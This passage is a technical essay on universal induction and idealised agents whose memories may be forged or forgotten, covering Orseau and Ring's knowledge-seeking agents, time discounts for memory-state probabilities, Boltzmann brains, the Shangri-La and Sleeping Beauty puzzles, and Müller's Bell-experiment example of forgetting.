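The reason is that the agents differ in which actions they leave untried. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take. A knowledge-seeking agent can't ignore the other actions, since they might rule out hypotheses. Suppose that a program could predict everything such an agent does. Then one could describe a second world that matches the true one as long as the agent acts as predicted and differs as soon as it does anything else. The agent would never do anything else,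 so it would never find out which world it was in. This contradicts a convergence result in Orseau (2011), *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, which proves for a class of time discounts that the agent explores its world optimally in the long run. Orseau and Ring conclude that the agent is unpredictable, and that nobody can keep forging the record of an unpredictable agent.

The 2011 convergence proof is enough for the counterfeit-memory argument, which considers only deterministic environments. Orseau says in an interview with Muehlhauser, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that the 2011 agent works only in such environments. In others it can mistake noise for information and might watch a detuned television forever. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau et al., 2013) presents a version without this fault, which also learns to predict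 the consequences of actions it doesn't take.

A more serious gap is that unpredictability does not make an agent impossible to fool. The contradiction shows that no program can predict *all* the agent's actions from some point on, but a forger needs only one correct prediction per modification, at moments it chooses. If the agent explored unpredictably at some steps and behaved computably at others, and a program could tell the two apart, an environment could keep making modifications at the computable steps forever. Orseau and Ring raise this possibility for the reward-seeking agent with added exploration, and their argument does not exclude it for the knowledge-seeking agent.

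Orseau and Ring give a different caveat, that an environment might avoid prediction altogether by turning the agent's present history into another consistent one through a syntactic transformation, such as swapping all the 0s and 1s. They say this swap is impossible because the agent's first action is always the same. Their argument works if the swap also changes the actions. If it changes only the observations, the first action stays the same, and the swap succeeds for some priors.

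A universal prior can treat the observations 0 and 1 exactly alike, giving every program the same weight as its mirror image, which swaps 0 and 1 in the program's output. Averaging any universal prior with its mirror image gives such a prior, and the result is still universal because no hypothesis loses more than half its weight. The knowledge-seeking agent's utility depends only on the total weight of the environments that still fit its history. With this prior, that total is the same for a history and its mirror image, so the agent takes the same action after both.

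An environment can now record each action correctly and then flip every observation in the memory. For example, "left, 0; right, 1; right, 1" becomes "left, 1; right, 0; right, 0". Each history passes both tests, and the environment modifies the memory at every step from the second on. This method depends on what the agent would have done after the history with flipped observations, but that is the same action the agent has just taken.

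Statement 3 is therefore false, because Orseau and Ring's framework allows any positive weights that sum to at most 1, including symmetrical ones. It might still be true for priors that treat the two symbols differently. A proof would have to rule out every other transformation of this kind and show that the agent is not predictable at any recognisable set of steps.

### Random policies and changed programs

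All these results assume a deterministic agent with a fixed program, and Orseau and Ring leave open what happens without those assumptions.

If the policy is random, a recorded action proves tampering only if the policy gives it a probability of zero. An agent that chooses between two levers by tossing a fair coin can never prove tampering from its recorded actions, because every sequence of them is equally likely. Other random policies can still allow the agent to find strong evidence. If an agent pulls the left lever 90 per cent of the time, whatever it has seen, and finds 50 right pulls among 100 recorded actions, the probability of at least that many is below one in 10²³, and tampering is a much better explanation. But if a forger knows the probabilities and draws the false actions from the same distribution, no statistical test on the actions can distinguish the false record from a true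 one. A deterministic policy would make proof possible again, but in some memory-modifying environments it would collect less reward than a random one.

Alexander and colleagues use a compromise in their software, for a different reason. Their agents can take random numbers from a fixed pool that programs may read but not change, so two copies with the same training act identically within one run. An agent with such a pool could repeat its past choices exactly, which would make Theorem 1's test work again. The pool would need the same protection as the watch, and it would also have to be secret, because a forger who could read it could repeat the choices too.

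An agent can also treat its recorded actions as evidence within its own model of the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, analyse a variant of AIXI called joint AIXI, which applies the universal prior to actions and observations together. In AIXI, an action can't count for or against any hypothesis, but in joint AIXI an out-of-character action lowers the weight of every hypothesis that predicted something else. This gives the agent graded evidence instead of a yes-or-no test, and the agent doesn't need to know its own policy. However, its hypotheses still describe a single string that only grows, so none of them can describe a record whose existing entries change.

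An agent that learns from its own actions can also be misled by them. Wyeth and Hutter prove that in a simple world where each observation repeats the agent's last action, some sequences of actions stop the joint prior from ever learning this pattern reliably. Normalising the prior, so that its probabilities always add up to 1, fixes the problem for all deterministic environments. Wyeth and Hutter treat the harmful sequences as a worst case that joint AIXI might never produce by itself. But if somebody else can write the agent's record, it may contain actions that the agent would never have chosen.

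Changing the agent's program undermines Theorem 1 more directly, because the test compares old actions with the present policy. Suppose the lever-pulling agent used to alternate between the levers whatever it saw, and somebody later gave it its current rule. Its memory correctly records "left, 1; right, 1", but under the current rule it should have stayed with the left lever, so it will reject a true history as false. A change of program can just as easily make the agent accept a false history. Some program would have produced any given finite record in which the same situation never leads to two different actions, and a visible history can't contain the same situation twice because it gets longer with every pair. The environment in Ring and Orseau's earlier model can rewrite the agent's program. If it could also rewrite the memory, it could invent any past and install a policy that fits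 it.

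## How probable is a memory state when the past is unknown?

A predictor that takes no actions and has only its present memory state, m, doesn't know what its memory held before or how many steps have passed. Orseau and Ring define the probability of m as the share of time that an environment spends in m, averaged over all environments. The average gives more weight to simpler environments, and the share of time gives more weight to earlier steps. The predictor can use this definition to make forecasts even if its memory has shrunk. But the forecasts depend on how quickly the weight of later steps falls, and Orseau and Ring suspect there may be no single right choice.

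### Why the simplicity of the state is not enough

Orseau and Ring first propose giving each memory state m the probability 2^(−K(m)), where K(m) is the length of the shortest program that outputs m, so that simple states are more probable than complicated ones. The universal prior M gives the probability that a sequence begins with a given string, and any sequence that begins with 101 also begins with 1 and 10. A memory state is a complete string, so a memory that holds 101 doesn't hold 10, and the probabilities of all strings of all lengths must add up to at most 1. They do, because the programs form a prefix-free set, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. The probability 2^(−K(m)) is the chance that a run of coin tosses begins with the shortest program for m, and no run can begin with the shortest programs for two different strings, so the sum of these chances can't exceed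 1.

This number contains no information about which environment produced m. Suppose the memory holds 101. In one world it holds 101 at every step, and in another it runs through all strings in order. The next state is 101 in the first world and 110 in the second. K(101) is the same in both, so the predictor can't use it to choose between them.

To choose, the predictor needs to know how much of its time each environment spends in 101. Long-run frequency won't work as a measure. An ordinary environment adds an observation to the memory at every step and never produces the same state twice, so each of its states has a long-run frequency of zero. Giving every step the same weight won't work either, because infinitely many equal weights add up to zero or infinity. Orseau and Ring therefore use a time discount γₜ with a finite sum Γ. For a deterministic environment q, the share of time in m is

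q\*(m) = (1/Γ) · the sum of γₜ over all steps t at which q outputs m,

and the probability of m is

ρ\*(m) = the sum over all environments q of w(q) · q\*(m),

where w(q) is the prior weight of q, for example 2^(−K(q)).

This works like a lottery. Draw an environment with probability w(q), then draw a step with probability γₜ/Γ, and look at the memory at that step. The probability of finding m is ρ\*(m). At each step the memory holds only one state, so the shares of a single environment add up to at most 1 over all possible states, and the total of ρ\*(m) is at most the sum of the prior weights, which can't exceed 1. (Orseau and Ring's text puts the limit for a single environment at Γ, but their formula divides by Γ, which makes it 1.)

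If the environment ν involves chance, its share of time in m becomes

ν\*(m) = (1/Γ) · the sum over all t of γₜ · ν(the memory at step t is m).

The last factor is itself a sum of probabilities, taken over every sequence of t − 1 earlier memory states that could have come before m, because the actual sequence is unknown. For example, if an environment fills the memory with three fresh coin tosses at each step, 101 has probability 1/8 at every step and therefore 1/8 overall, whatever the discount.

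The predictor doesn't need to know the time to use any of these formulas, because each one sums over all steps. It can also calculate the probability of each step. If the environment always outputs 101, the memory contains no evidence about the time, so step t has probability γₜ/Γ. With the discount 2^(−t), the predictor assigns probability one half to being at the first step.

Bayes's rule then gives each environment its share of belief after the predictor finds m in its memory:

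share of ν = w(ν) · ν\*(m) / ρ\*(m).

Orseau and Ring don't write out a formula for the next memory state, but one follows from the same lottery. Draw an environment and a step as before, and look at the memory at that step and at the one after. The probability that m′ comes next is

[the sum over ν and t of w(ν) · (γₜ/Γ) · ν(m at step t, then m′ at step t + 1)] / ρ\*(m).

The numerator counts only some of the moments that the denominator counts, so the fraction can't exceed 1. m′ also doesn't have to begin with m. An environment that outputs 10110 and then 100 gives this change a positive probability, whereas the ratio M(xy)/M(x) gave it a probability of zero.

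### How the discount changes the forecast

Suppose the memory holds 101 and there are only two environments. Environment A always outputs 101 and has a prior weight of 2^(−10). Environment B lists all strings in order of length (the empty string, 0, 1, 00, 01 and so on) and has a prior weight of 2^(−5). It outputs 101 only at step 13.

A is always in 101, so its weight stays at 1/1024 under any discount. B's weight is 1/32 times the discount for step 13.

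| Discount | Weight of A | Weight of B | Odds | Probability that 101 comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(−t) | 1/1024 | 1/262,144 | 256 to 1 for A | 99.6% |
| 1/(t(t+1)) | 1/1024 | 1/5824 | 5.7 to 1 for A | 85% |
| 1/20 for the first 20 steps, then 0 | 1/1024 | 1/640 | 1.6 to 1 for B | 38% |

The memory and the prior are the same in all three rows, and each discount sums to 1. The third discount ends at a fixed step, like Hutter's original formula for AIXI. If that step were the tenth, B would have no weight, because it wouldn't have reached 101 by then.

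Orseau and Ring use the agent's horizon function as the discount, which determines how much the agent cares about later steps. Two predictors with the same memory and the same prior could then make different predictions because one is more patient than the other. Patience is a preference, and it is hard to see why it should be evidence about the world. Orseau and Ring allow for a separate discount for beliefs but leave open how to choose it.

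The forecast also depends on what counts as a step. Suppose B keeps each string in memory for two steps. The memory passes through the same strings in the same order, and a predictor with no other record can't notice the repetition. But 101 now occurs at steps 25 and 26. Under 2^(−t), this change divides B's weight by about 2,700 and raises the odds for A from 256 to 1 to about 700,000 to 1. Under 1/(t(t+1)), it divides B's weight by only 1.9.

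### Stored states and lists of every state

*Solomonoff induction without perfect memory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a different definition for the same problem. A single number encodes the agent's entire memory, and the agent infers both its past and its future from that number. Each hypothesis about the world is weighted by its simplicity, as usual, but this weight is multiplied by an age penalty that shrinks it if the present state appears late. The penalty depends on when the state first appears, since the post gives a state that has always been there an age of zero.

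The post's definition differs from Orseau and Ring's mainly in what must add up to 1. Orseau and Ring give probabilities to all memory states and then compare environments. The post compares hypotheses only for the state the agent actually has, then rescales the result. Its age penalties can therefore have an infinite sum, which lets them fall much more slowly than a time discount.

The post designs the penalty to hold down two kinds of false hypothesis, both of which can fit any memory at all.

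The **stored-state** hypothesis, which the post calls "timeless", runs the true world without outputting anything until step T, then outputs the state at that step forever. It explains the memory perfectly and predicts that nothing will ever change. Its program needs no bits to specify an age, but it must specify T, which usually takes about log₂ T bits.

The **list hypothesis** outputs every possible state in order, like environment B. The post calls it the "Boltzmann brain" hypothesis, after a puzzle in physics about observers that arise by chance. Its program is very short, but long memories appear extremely late in the list. A 1,000-bit memory doesn't appear until at least step 2^1000.

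The post aims to make both hypotheses equally weak compared with the truth. It assumes that the agent keeps recording what it observes, so the number that encodes its memory grows exponentially with its age. Together, these requirements roughly determine the penalty. If the memory grows by one bit per step, the state of an agent of age T appears in the list at about step 2^T. The stored-state hypothesis loses a factor of about T because it must specify T. For the list to lose the same factor, the penalty must be about 1/T at step 2^T, or about 1/log₂ t at step t.

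The table below compares this penalty with two time discounts for an agent of age 1,000 with 1,000 bits of memory. It assumes that specifying the age takes 10 bits, that the stored-state program needs no other extra instructions, and that the program for the list is 20 bits shorter than the one for the true world. Each cell shows which of the two hypotheses has more weight and by how much.

| Weight of step t | True world or stored state? | True world or list? |
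|---|---|---|
| 2^(−t) | Stored state, by 2^990 to 1 | True world, by more than 2^(10^300) to 1 |
| 1/(t(t+1)) | Stored state, by about 980 to 1 | True world, by at least 2^1960 to 1 |
| 1/(1 + log₂ t), first appearance only | True world, by 93 to 1 | List, by about 11,500 to 1 |

Both time discounts make the list negligible, but they also penalize waiting 1,000 steps for the state more than storing it. The age penalty solves that problem but makes the list hard to get rid of. In this example, the true world overtakes the list only after about 27 million steps, and each further bit in the program for the true world roughly doubles that time. In ordinary universal induction, those 20 extra bits would add a total of 20 bits of prediction error over the predictor's whole life.

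The post conjectures that its method would recover the rules of some cellular automata from a single late state. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update by the same simple rule. The example suggests the state might have to be very late.

A reader of the post objected that an agent could store its past as the shortest program that reproduces it, so its memory might grow much more slowly than the argument assumes. If the 1,000 bits compress to 30, the list reaches the compressed memory before step 2^31, where the age penalty is only about three times as severe as for the true world at step 1,000. The list would keep most of the advantage of its shorter program, so an agent that manages its memory well would be worse off.

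### Why the stored-state hypothesis never goes away

Under Orseau and Ring's definition, a better discount can't fully solve the problem of stored states. If each environment has the universal weight 2^(−K(q)) and the discount is computable, then ρ\*(m) equals 2^(−K(m)) up to a constant factor.

The total probability of a memory state m, ρ\*(m), is roughly 2^(−K(m)). It can't be much smaller, because the environment that always outputs m needs a program only slightly longer than the shortest program for m. It can't be much larger, because a computer can approach ρ\* from below, and 2^(−K(m)) dominates every semimeasure on memory states that has this property, just as the mixture ξ dominates each of its hypotheses. Orseau and Ring's first proposal was therefore roughly right about the total probability of a memory state, and only failed to specify how to divide that total among the environments.

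But the lower limit comes from a single environment, the one that always outputs m. The total is never more than a constant times this environment's contribution, so the stored-state hypothesis always keeps at least a fixed, possibly very small, share of belief, however long and orderly the memory becomes. The predictor therefore always gives at least that much probability to finding its memory unchanged at the next step. If the memory grows at every step, the squared errors add up without limit, so Solomonoff's convergence theorem has no equivalent for this predictor.

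In an example from Orseau and Ring, the memory consists of L ones. One candidate environment always outputs L ones, and the other outputs one more 1 at each step. With the discount 2^(−K(t)), the two have about the same weight, because having to specify the length L lowers the first environment's weight about as much as the discount at step L lowers the second's.

The age penalty avoids the fixed share because its weights have an infinite sum, so the upper limit on the total no longer applies. It still fails at some steps. A number such as 2^(2^n) is enormous but has a very short description, so specifying the stored-state hypothesis at that step takes far fewer than log₂ T bits, and the hypothesis can outweigh the true one.

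The post also considers an agent that reapplies the method at every step and keeps no record of the previous step. Suppose the example with A and B and the discount 1/(t(t+1)) also includes a third environment, which always outputs 110 and has the same weight as A. An agent with 101 in its memory favours A, in which the memory always holds 101. If it then finds 110, it favours the new environment over B by 6.6 to 1 and concludes that its memory has always held 110. At both steps it prefers a world in which memory never changes, even though its memory has just changed. The post describes this as an agent that would never notice if the laws of physics drifted.

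### Are the memories a random fluctuation?

In physics, a Boltzmann brain is an observer that forms by chance in a disordered gas, complete with false memories of an orderly past, and soon dissolves. *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument* (2024) gives the usual argument for suspecting that one is a Boltzmann brain. The argument assumes that every history that fits the present evidence is equally probable. Entropy, a measure of disorder, was supposedly lower in the past than it is now, and states of lower entropy are less probable. A random fluctuation that produced the present directly is therefore more probable than an even more orderly past that led to it.

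This conclusion undermines itself, because the evidence for the physics behind it comes from the same memories. *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017) calls theories that lead to it "cognitively unstable" and recommends giving them a prior probability of zero or nearly zero. Ebtekar's *Information dynamics and the arrow of time* (2021) instead attributes the problem to the assumption that all states are equally probable. Suppose the whole world is a string of 20 bits, and the agent's memory is the first ten, 0101010101. If all strings are equally probable, so are the 1,024 possible endings, and the chance that the pattern continues is under 0.1 per cent. The chance that it continues for another ten bits would be just as low if the memory were twice as long.

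Ebtekar shows that an agent couldn't escape this prior even if it could choose any laws of physics that never reduce total entropy. To copy the state of its environment into its memory, the agent needs a blank memory or some other orderly system to start with, because overwriting the old contents would reduce entropy. If it regards all states of the universe as equally probable, it can't be confident that it has either. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) let the agent start with a gigabyte of memory that it knows to be mostly blank. It can then make some measurements, but its beliefs never contain more than a gigabyte of information about the universe. In physical units that is less than 10^(−13) joules per kelvin, far too little to justify belief in any large-scale structure.

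With a universal prior, the agent gives more weight to simpler ways of filling in the world beyond its memories. A world that agrees with the memories is usually simpler than one where coherent memories sit in the middle of noise, so the agent trusts its memories. Ebtekar claims that this works even for physical theories that predict many more Boltzmann brains than ordinary ones, because the universal prior doesn't weigh all brains equally. He leaves the detailed estimate to future work. Müller also argues that algorithmic probability dissolves the Boltzmann brain puzzle.

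Orseau and Ring's definition gives a rough version of the missing estimate. Suppose a universe produces an ordinary observer with a certain 1,000-bit memory at step 1,000, and later decays into a random gas that lasts forever. At each step, the gas produces exactly that memory with probability 2^(−1000), so the expected number of Boltzmann brains with that memory is infinite. But the discounts add up to 1, so the expected total weight of these brains is at most 2^(−1000). With the discount 1/(t(t+1)), the ordinary observer has a weight of about 2^(−20), so the odds that the memories are genuine are at least 2^980 to 1.

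Both kinds of observer in this example live under the same laws, so the simplicity of the laws can't make one more probable than the other. The difference in probability comes entirely from the discount, or from whatever else makes some moments harder to specify than others. Ebtekar's description of a physical state includes the time t, which amounts to a discount of 2^(−K(t)). The solution to the puzzle is therefore only as convincing as the case for discounting observers according to when they exist.

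Ebtekar and colleagues think the puzzle has little to do with cosmology. They argue that an agent without an inductive bias, meaning a prior preference for some patterns over others, would have to regard itself as a Boltzmann brain even in a universe that contained none. They reject a proposal by Wolpert and colleagues to start from partial information about the universe at the Big Bang and at the present day, because nobody can observe either directly.

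### Is there a right way to weigh time?

Orseau and Ring mention that counting only the first occurrence of a memory state would remove the need for a discount, but they doubt that this would reflect the state's real probability. An environment would then give probability 1 to every state it ever produces and 0 to all others. Environment B would have 32 times the weight of A after 101, and would fit every other memory equally well. B's probabilities would also add up to infinity. An environment that produced a state a million times would give it the same probability as one that produced it once. Whether identical moments should count more than once is also a central question in the Sleeping Beauty problem.

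They also suggest the discount 2^(−K(t)), which they describe as being as close as possible to a uniform weighting. For any computable discount, 2^(−K(t)) is at least some fixed fraction of it at every step, so it never gives a late step much less weight than that discount does. It still gives more weight to steps with simple numbers, and like K it is incomputable.

This discount also makes the list a viable hypothesis again. An orderly memory's position in the list has a short description, even if the number is enormous. A memory of L ones, for example, appears at step 2^(L+1) − 1. In general, describing the position of m takes about as many bits as describing m, so the list gets a weight of about 2^(−K(m)), up to a constant factor, and always keeps a fixed share of belief. After a thousand ones, it predicts that the next memory state will be 1,001 zeros. Under the weighting closest to uniform,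 the predictor can therefore never dismiss either the stored state or the list. A random gas doesn't benefit in the same way, since there is no particular step at which it is certain to produce m.

Orseau and Ring conclude that there may be "no perfect, canonical way to assign these probabilities". If the agent can act, there is another choice to make, because the formula must also weight the action sequences the agent might have taken.

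In ordinary universal induction, a bad choice of reference machine adds only a fixed amount to the predictor's total error. But a predictor that has only its present memory state applies its discount afresh at every step, so a bad choice can keep causing errors for as long as the predictor exists.

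## What should an observer who may have forgotten expect next?

Orseau and Ring's predictor starts from a fixed prior at every step and combines it with whatever its memory holds now, so anything it has forgotten doesn't affect its predictions. Philosophers disagree about whether a person who may have forgotten something should reason this way. Much of their debate concerns two cases, a traveller's arrival in Shangri-La and the Sleeping Beauty problem. The physicist Markus Müller is looking for a law that gives the chance of moving from any memory state to any other, which would be more than a rule of belief, but he hasn't yet been able to write it down.

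### Ordinary updating only adds evidence

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes two core norms for credences. They should behave like probabilities, and they should change by conditionalization, which means that after evidence E the new credence in a claim A is

cr(A and E) / cr(E),

where cr stands for the old credences. The ratio M(xy)/M(x) in universal induction is an instance of this rule.

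Conditionalization never removes a certainty. If cr(A) is 1, then cr(A and E) equals cr(E), so the updated credence in A, cr(A and E)/cr(E), is also 1 whatever E is. Under this rule, someone who is certain tonight that they ate spaghetti must still be certain of it in forty years. Forgetting the meal would violate the rule, which doesn't specify what a person who has already forgotten should believe.

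Frank Arntzenius's 2003 paper *Some problems for conditionalization and reflection* describes a stranger case, in which a traveller should become less certain without having forgotten anything. Two paths lead to Shangri-La, one by the mountains and one by the sea. An ancient law, quoted from the paper in *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains*, lets travellers enter only if they no longer know, once inside, which path they took. The guardians toss a fair coin and send the traveller by the mountains if it lands heads and by the sea if it lands tails. If she comes by the sea, they replace her memories of the sea with false memories of the mountains as she enters; otherwise they leave her memory alone. She knows all this in advance.

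Suppose the coin lands heads. On the road she can see the mountains, which she couldn't see from the sea path, so she is rightly certain of heads. Once inside, she remembers the mountains, but she would have had that memory after tails too. Her credence in heads should therefore be

(½ · 1) / (½ · 1 + ½ · 1) = ½.

Nobody has altered her memory, and everything in it is true. The only evidence she has lost is the view from the road, which nobody could forge. Conditionalization would keep her credence at 1.

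The drop depends on how reliable the guardians are. If they replace the memories nine times out of ten, her credence in heads should be 1/1.9, or 53 per cent. If they replace them one time in ten, her credence should be 91 per cent.

Her certainty on the road is correct even though she knows she will soon give it up. This is a counterexample to the reflection principle, according to which people should now defer to the credences they expect to have later.

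### Going back to the prior

The usual repair is to keep one prior for life and condition it, at each moment, on all the evidence available at that moment:

cr(A) = up(A | present evidence).

Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, calls the fixed prior an "ur-prior" and denotes it *up*. He finds rules of this form in Rudolf Carnap's work from 1950 and in later work by several philosophers, including Michael Titelbaum and himself. In Shangri-La, the present evidence is a memory of mountains, and the rule gives a probability of one half.

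If an agent loses no evidence and makes no mistakes, the repair changes nothing, because conditioning on two pieces of evidence in turn gives the same result as conditioning on both together. The two rules differ after a mistake, which is another of Meacham's reasons for considering the repair. In the diary example, the four-hypothesis machine gave alternation 76 per cent and the fair coin 19 per cent after 0101. Suppose the predictor accidentally swaps these figures and the next entry is 0. Conditionalization starts from the swapped figures and gives alternation 33 per cent, while going back to the prior gives the correct 89 per cent.

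Philosophers disagree about whether an ur-prior is the credences a person should have with no evidence, the credences they actually began with, or their standards for weighing evidence. Universal induction already has a prior, so this dispute matters less there. Orseau and Ring's formula for an environment's share of belief is an instance of the repaired rule, with "my memory now holds m" as the evidence.

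The repair works only if the prior itself is safe from tampering. If the guardians could also rewrite the traveller's prior, she could arrive with any credence they liked. She knows about the guardians' law and the coin toss only from memory, so if her memories of mountains are open to doubt, these are too. A universal prior gives some weight to worlds in which the guardians are also a false memory, and less weight the longer the programs for those worlds are.

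### Does the lost evidence still count?

Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, rejects the assumption that an agent's evidence depends only on the agent's present state. He uses a variant of Shangri-La to argue that people can sometimes reason directly from facts about the past that they have kept as evidence, rather than inferring the past from how things currently seem. On such a view, a traveller who came by the mountains could have better evidence than one who came by the sea, even though they have the same memories.

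This may be a good account of human knowledge, but it doesn't let a computing agent act any differently. The two travellers have the same memory state, and a deterministic program gives the same output whenever it reads the same input. If the program gives the answer "certainly the mountains" for the mountain traveller, it gives the same answer for the sea traveller.

An objection based on accuracy is harder to dismiss. In *Shangri La Variations*, Schwarz imagines a traveller on the mountain path who can choose in advance how her beliefs will change at the gate. If she wants them to be accurate, she should plan to stay confident that she came by the mountains. Her squared error is 0 if she stays certain and 1/4 if she drops to one half.

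But the answer changes if she chooses before the coin toss. If she must have the same credence c in heads whenever she remembers mountains, her expected squared error is

½(1 − c)² + ½c²,

which is 1/4 at c = ½ and 1/2 at c = 1. The plan made on the road does better because she already knows the result of the toss when she makes it. If the guardians leave such plans alone, a sea traveller can carry in a plan to believe in the sea, and the plan works as a hidden memory of the road. If they forge the plan as well, every traveller arrives with a plan to believe in the mountains and can work out that she would have had it either way. The designer of an agent has to choose its program before the toss, and so should choose one half.

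*Evidentialism and time-slice epistemology* uses a case with no memory loss to distinguish what a person's present evidence supports from what it is rational to believe. Fred gives his duplication machine an even chance of working and steps inside. Afterwards his evidence supports "it works" to degree 2/3, but according to the post his credence should stay at 1/2, as ordinary conditionalization also requires. One way to get 2/3 is to count people, since two people have Fred's memories if the machine works and only one does if it fails.

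The repaired rule can give either answer, depending on the prior. Fred should conclude that the machine probably works if each copy of him gets the full weight of its hypothesis, but that the chances are still even if the copies share that weight. To use the rule, an agent needs a prior over moments and copies as well as over worlds.

### What does a second waking cost?

The same choice determines the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which Beauty must judge how likely heads is when she can't tell a Monday waking after heads from a Monday or Tuesday waking after tails. Adam Elga argued in 2000 that the probability is one third, and David Lewis replied in 2001 that it is one half.

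A universal prior weights each possible waking according to the length of the program that produces Beauty's memories and then whatever she sees next. These programs can all contain the same laws of physics and differ only in the instructions that pick out a waking. Each extra bit of instructions halves the weight. The results below give each weight relative to that of the waking after heads.

| Extra bits for tails, Monday | Extra bits for tails, Tuesday | Heads | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | Heads, once she learns it is Monday |
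|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| 0 | 5 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 67% |

The last two rows are the rival answers that two bridging rules gave earlier. They differ only in the length of the description needed to specify a waking, since the coin, the experimenters and Beauty's memories are the same in both.

If the Tuesday waking carries no extra penalty, Beauty's credence in heads is Elga's one third. As the penalty grows, the Tuesday waking loses weight and her credence rises towards Lewis's one half. Lewis reached one half differently, by dividing the weight of tails between its two wakings, as in the bottom row. The experimenters could tell Beauty that it is Monday and toss the coin that evening. Under Lewis's division, she would then believe before the toss that a fair coin has a two-thirds chance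 of landing heads, which seems strange.

The theory doesn't determine these program lengths, because changing the reference machine can change them by far more than five bits. Beauty can't make up for a bad choice of machine by collecting more data, because if the coin lands tails, she loses whatever she learned on Monday.

Repeating the experiment doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose the experimenters run it every week and tell Beauty the result at the end of each waking. She records it in a log, and they erase Monday's entry whenever they erase her memory of Monday. The log therefore has one entry per week, and about half are heads. A universal predictor given the log will learn to assign heads a probability of one half. But only a third of her wakings follow heads, so predicting one half gives her an average squared error of 0.25 per waking, while predicting one third would give 0.22.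 Her log is a biased sample of her wakings, and she can't detect the bias from the log itself.

Orseau and Ring's time discount also determines how much Tuesday is penalised relative to Monday. With the discount 2^(−t), each step has half the weight of the one before, so the penalty is one bit and the probability of heads is 40 per cent. With 1/(t(t+1)), the penalty is almost zero if Beauty is already 1,000 steps old, and the probability of heads is very nearly one third. If only the first occurrence of a memory state counts, the probability is one half.

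Müller (2024) points out in *Algorithmic idealism* that the principle of indifference, which gives identical moments equal weight, doesn't follow from physics and has to be added to it. The principle also has no clear meaning in some cases. Suppose somebody makes infinitely many copies of a person, each slightly less like the original than the one before. The copies can't all have the same positive probability, and there is no obvious place to stop counting.

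A series of bets shows why Beauty's credence matters. On Sunday a bookmaker offers her a bet that loses £15 on heads and wins £15 on tails. At each waking he offers another that wins £10 on heads and loses £10 on tails. He adds a few pence to every bet to make it attractive. If Beauty gives heads a credence of one half throughout and judges each bet separately, she accepts them all. On heads she loses £15 and wins £10, and on tails she wins £15 and loses £10 twice, so she loses about £5 either way. With a credence of one third she would refuse the waking bets. But she could also refuse them with a credence of one half, if she took into account that on tails she will make the same decision on both Monday and Tuesday. So bets alone can't show which credence is correct. The absent-minded driver, a problem from game theory, raises the same difficulty about repeated decisions.

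### The law that Müller wanted

In *Law without law*, Müller treats the probability of an observer's next memory state as an objective chance. An insect crawling along the edge of a table may be too simple to have beliefs, but there is still a high chance that its next state will be one of falling. Müller wants to calculate such chances from the observer's present state alone, without assuming an external world.

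He starts from three postulates that he would like to use:

- At each moment an observer is in some state, and the possible states correspond to the finite strings of bits.
- From any state x there is a chance P(y|x) of being in any other state y next, given by a version of algorithmic probability.
- The theory predicts only what comes out the same for every universal machine. It uses no external world, laws of physics or clock.

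In the theory he actually develops, Müller weakens the middle postulate so that an observer in state x can move only to x0 or x1. He calls these postulates "deficient" because they leave out forgetting.

He can't define the probabilities he wanted, because algorithmic probability relies on a machine that never erases its output. He would need a different model of computation that assigns a probability to every change of state, including losses, and he says he doesn't know what it would look like.

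Orseau and Ring's lottery over environments and moments gives a probability for moving from 10110 to 100, but it wouldn't satisfy Müller's postulates because it needs a time discount. Changing the universal machine changes algorithmic probability by at most a constant factor, whereas replacing 2^(−t) with 1/(t(t+1)) can change the weight of a late moment by an arbitrarily large factor. Predictions that depend on the discount would not be the same for everyone, and a discount over time steps reintroduces the clock that Müller wanted to avoid.

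### Alice's forgotten runs

Müller has no general law of forgetting, but he works through one example of what it might lead to. It is based on a Bell experiment, which tests whether two distant systems could be following instructions they shared beforehand.

Alice has one device near her and another far away. Each device has a setting, 0 or 1, and gives a result of +1 or −1. No signal can travel between the devices in time to affect the results. Let E(a, b) be the average product of the two results when Alice's setting is a and the distant setting is b. It is 1 if the results always agree and −1 if they always differ. The CHSH value, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, is the size of

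E(0,0) + E(0,1) + E(1,0) − E(1,1).

If the devices follow shared instructions, this can't be more than 2. Suppose the instructions fix Alice's result as v₀ or v₁ and the distant result as w₀ or w₁, depending on the setting. The four products then combine into v₀(w₀ + w₁) + v₁(w₀ − w₁). Since w₀ and w₁ are each +1 or −1, one of the brackets is 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so the total is 2 or −2. The average over many sets of instructions must therefore lie between −2 and 2. Quantum systems can reach 2√2, or about 2.83, so physicists say they violate the limit. The largest arithmetically possible value is 4.

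In Müller's example, each run uses one of four sets of instructions, chosen at random with equal probability.

| Instructions | Alice's result, setting 0 | Alice's result, setting 1 | Distant result, setting 0 | Distant result, setting 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | forget | +1 | +1 |
| B | forget | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| C | forget | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| D | −1 | forget | −1 | −1 |

Alice begins in state x. She remembers her life so far, has just seen 9:00 on her watch, and is about to start her first run. When the run starts, her state becomes x1. If the instructions give her a result, she learns it, which adds another bit to the end of her state. If the instructions are to forget, the last bit disappears and she is back in state x, about to start what she takes to be her first run. This repeats until she gets a result.

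Whichever setting she uses, two of the four sets of instructions make her forget, so she returns to x in half the runs. With setting 0 she remembers only runs with A and D, in which the two results always agree. With setting 1 she remembers only B and C. In those runs the results agree if the distant setting is 0 and differ if it is 1. The averages in her memory are therefore 1, 1, 1 and −1, and the CHSH value is

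1 + 1 + 1 − (−1) = 4.

An outside observer with a complete record could count each forgotten run as a 0. This would halve every average and make the CHSH value exactly 2, which is within the limit for shared instructions.

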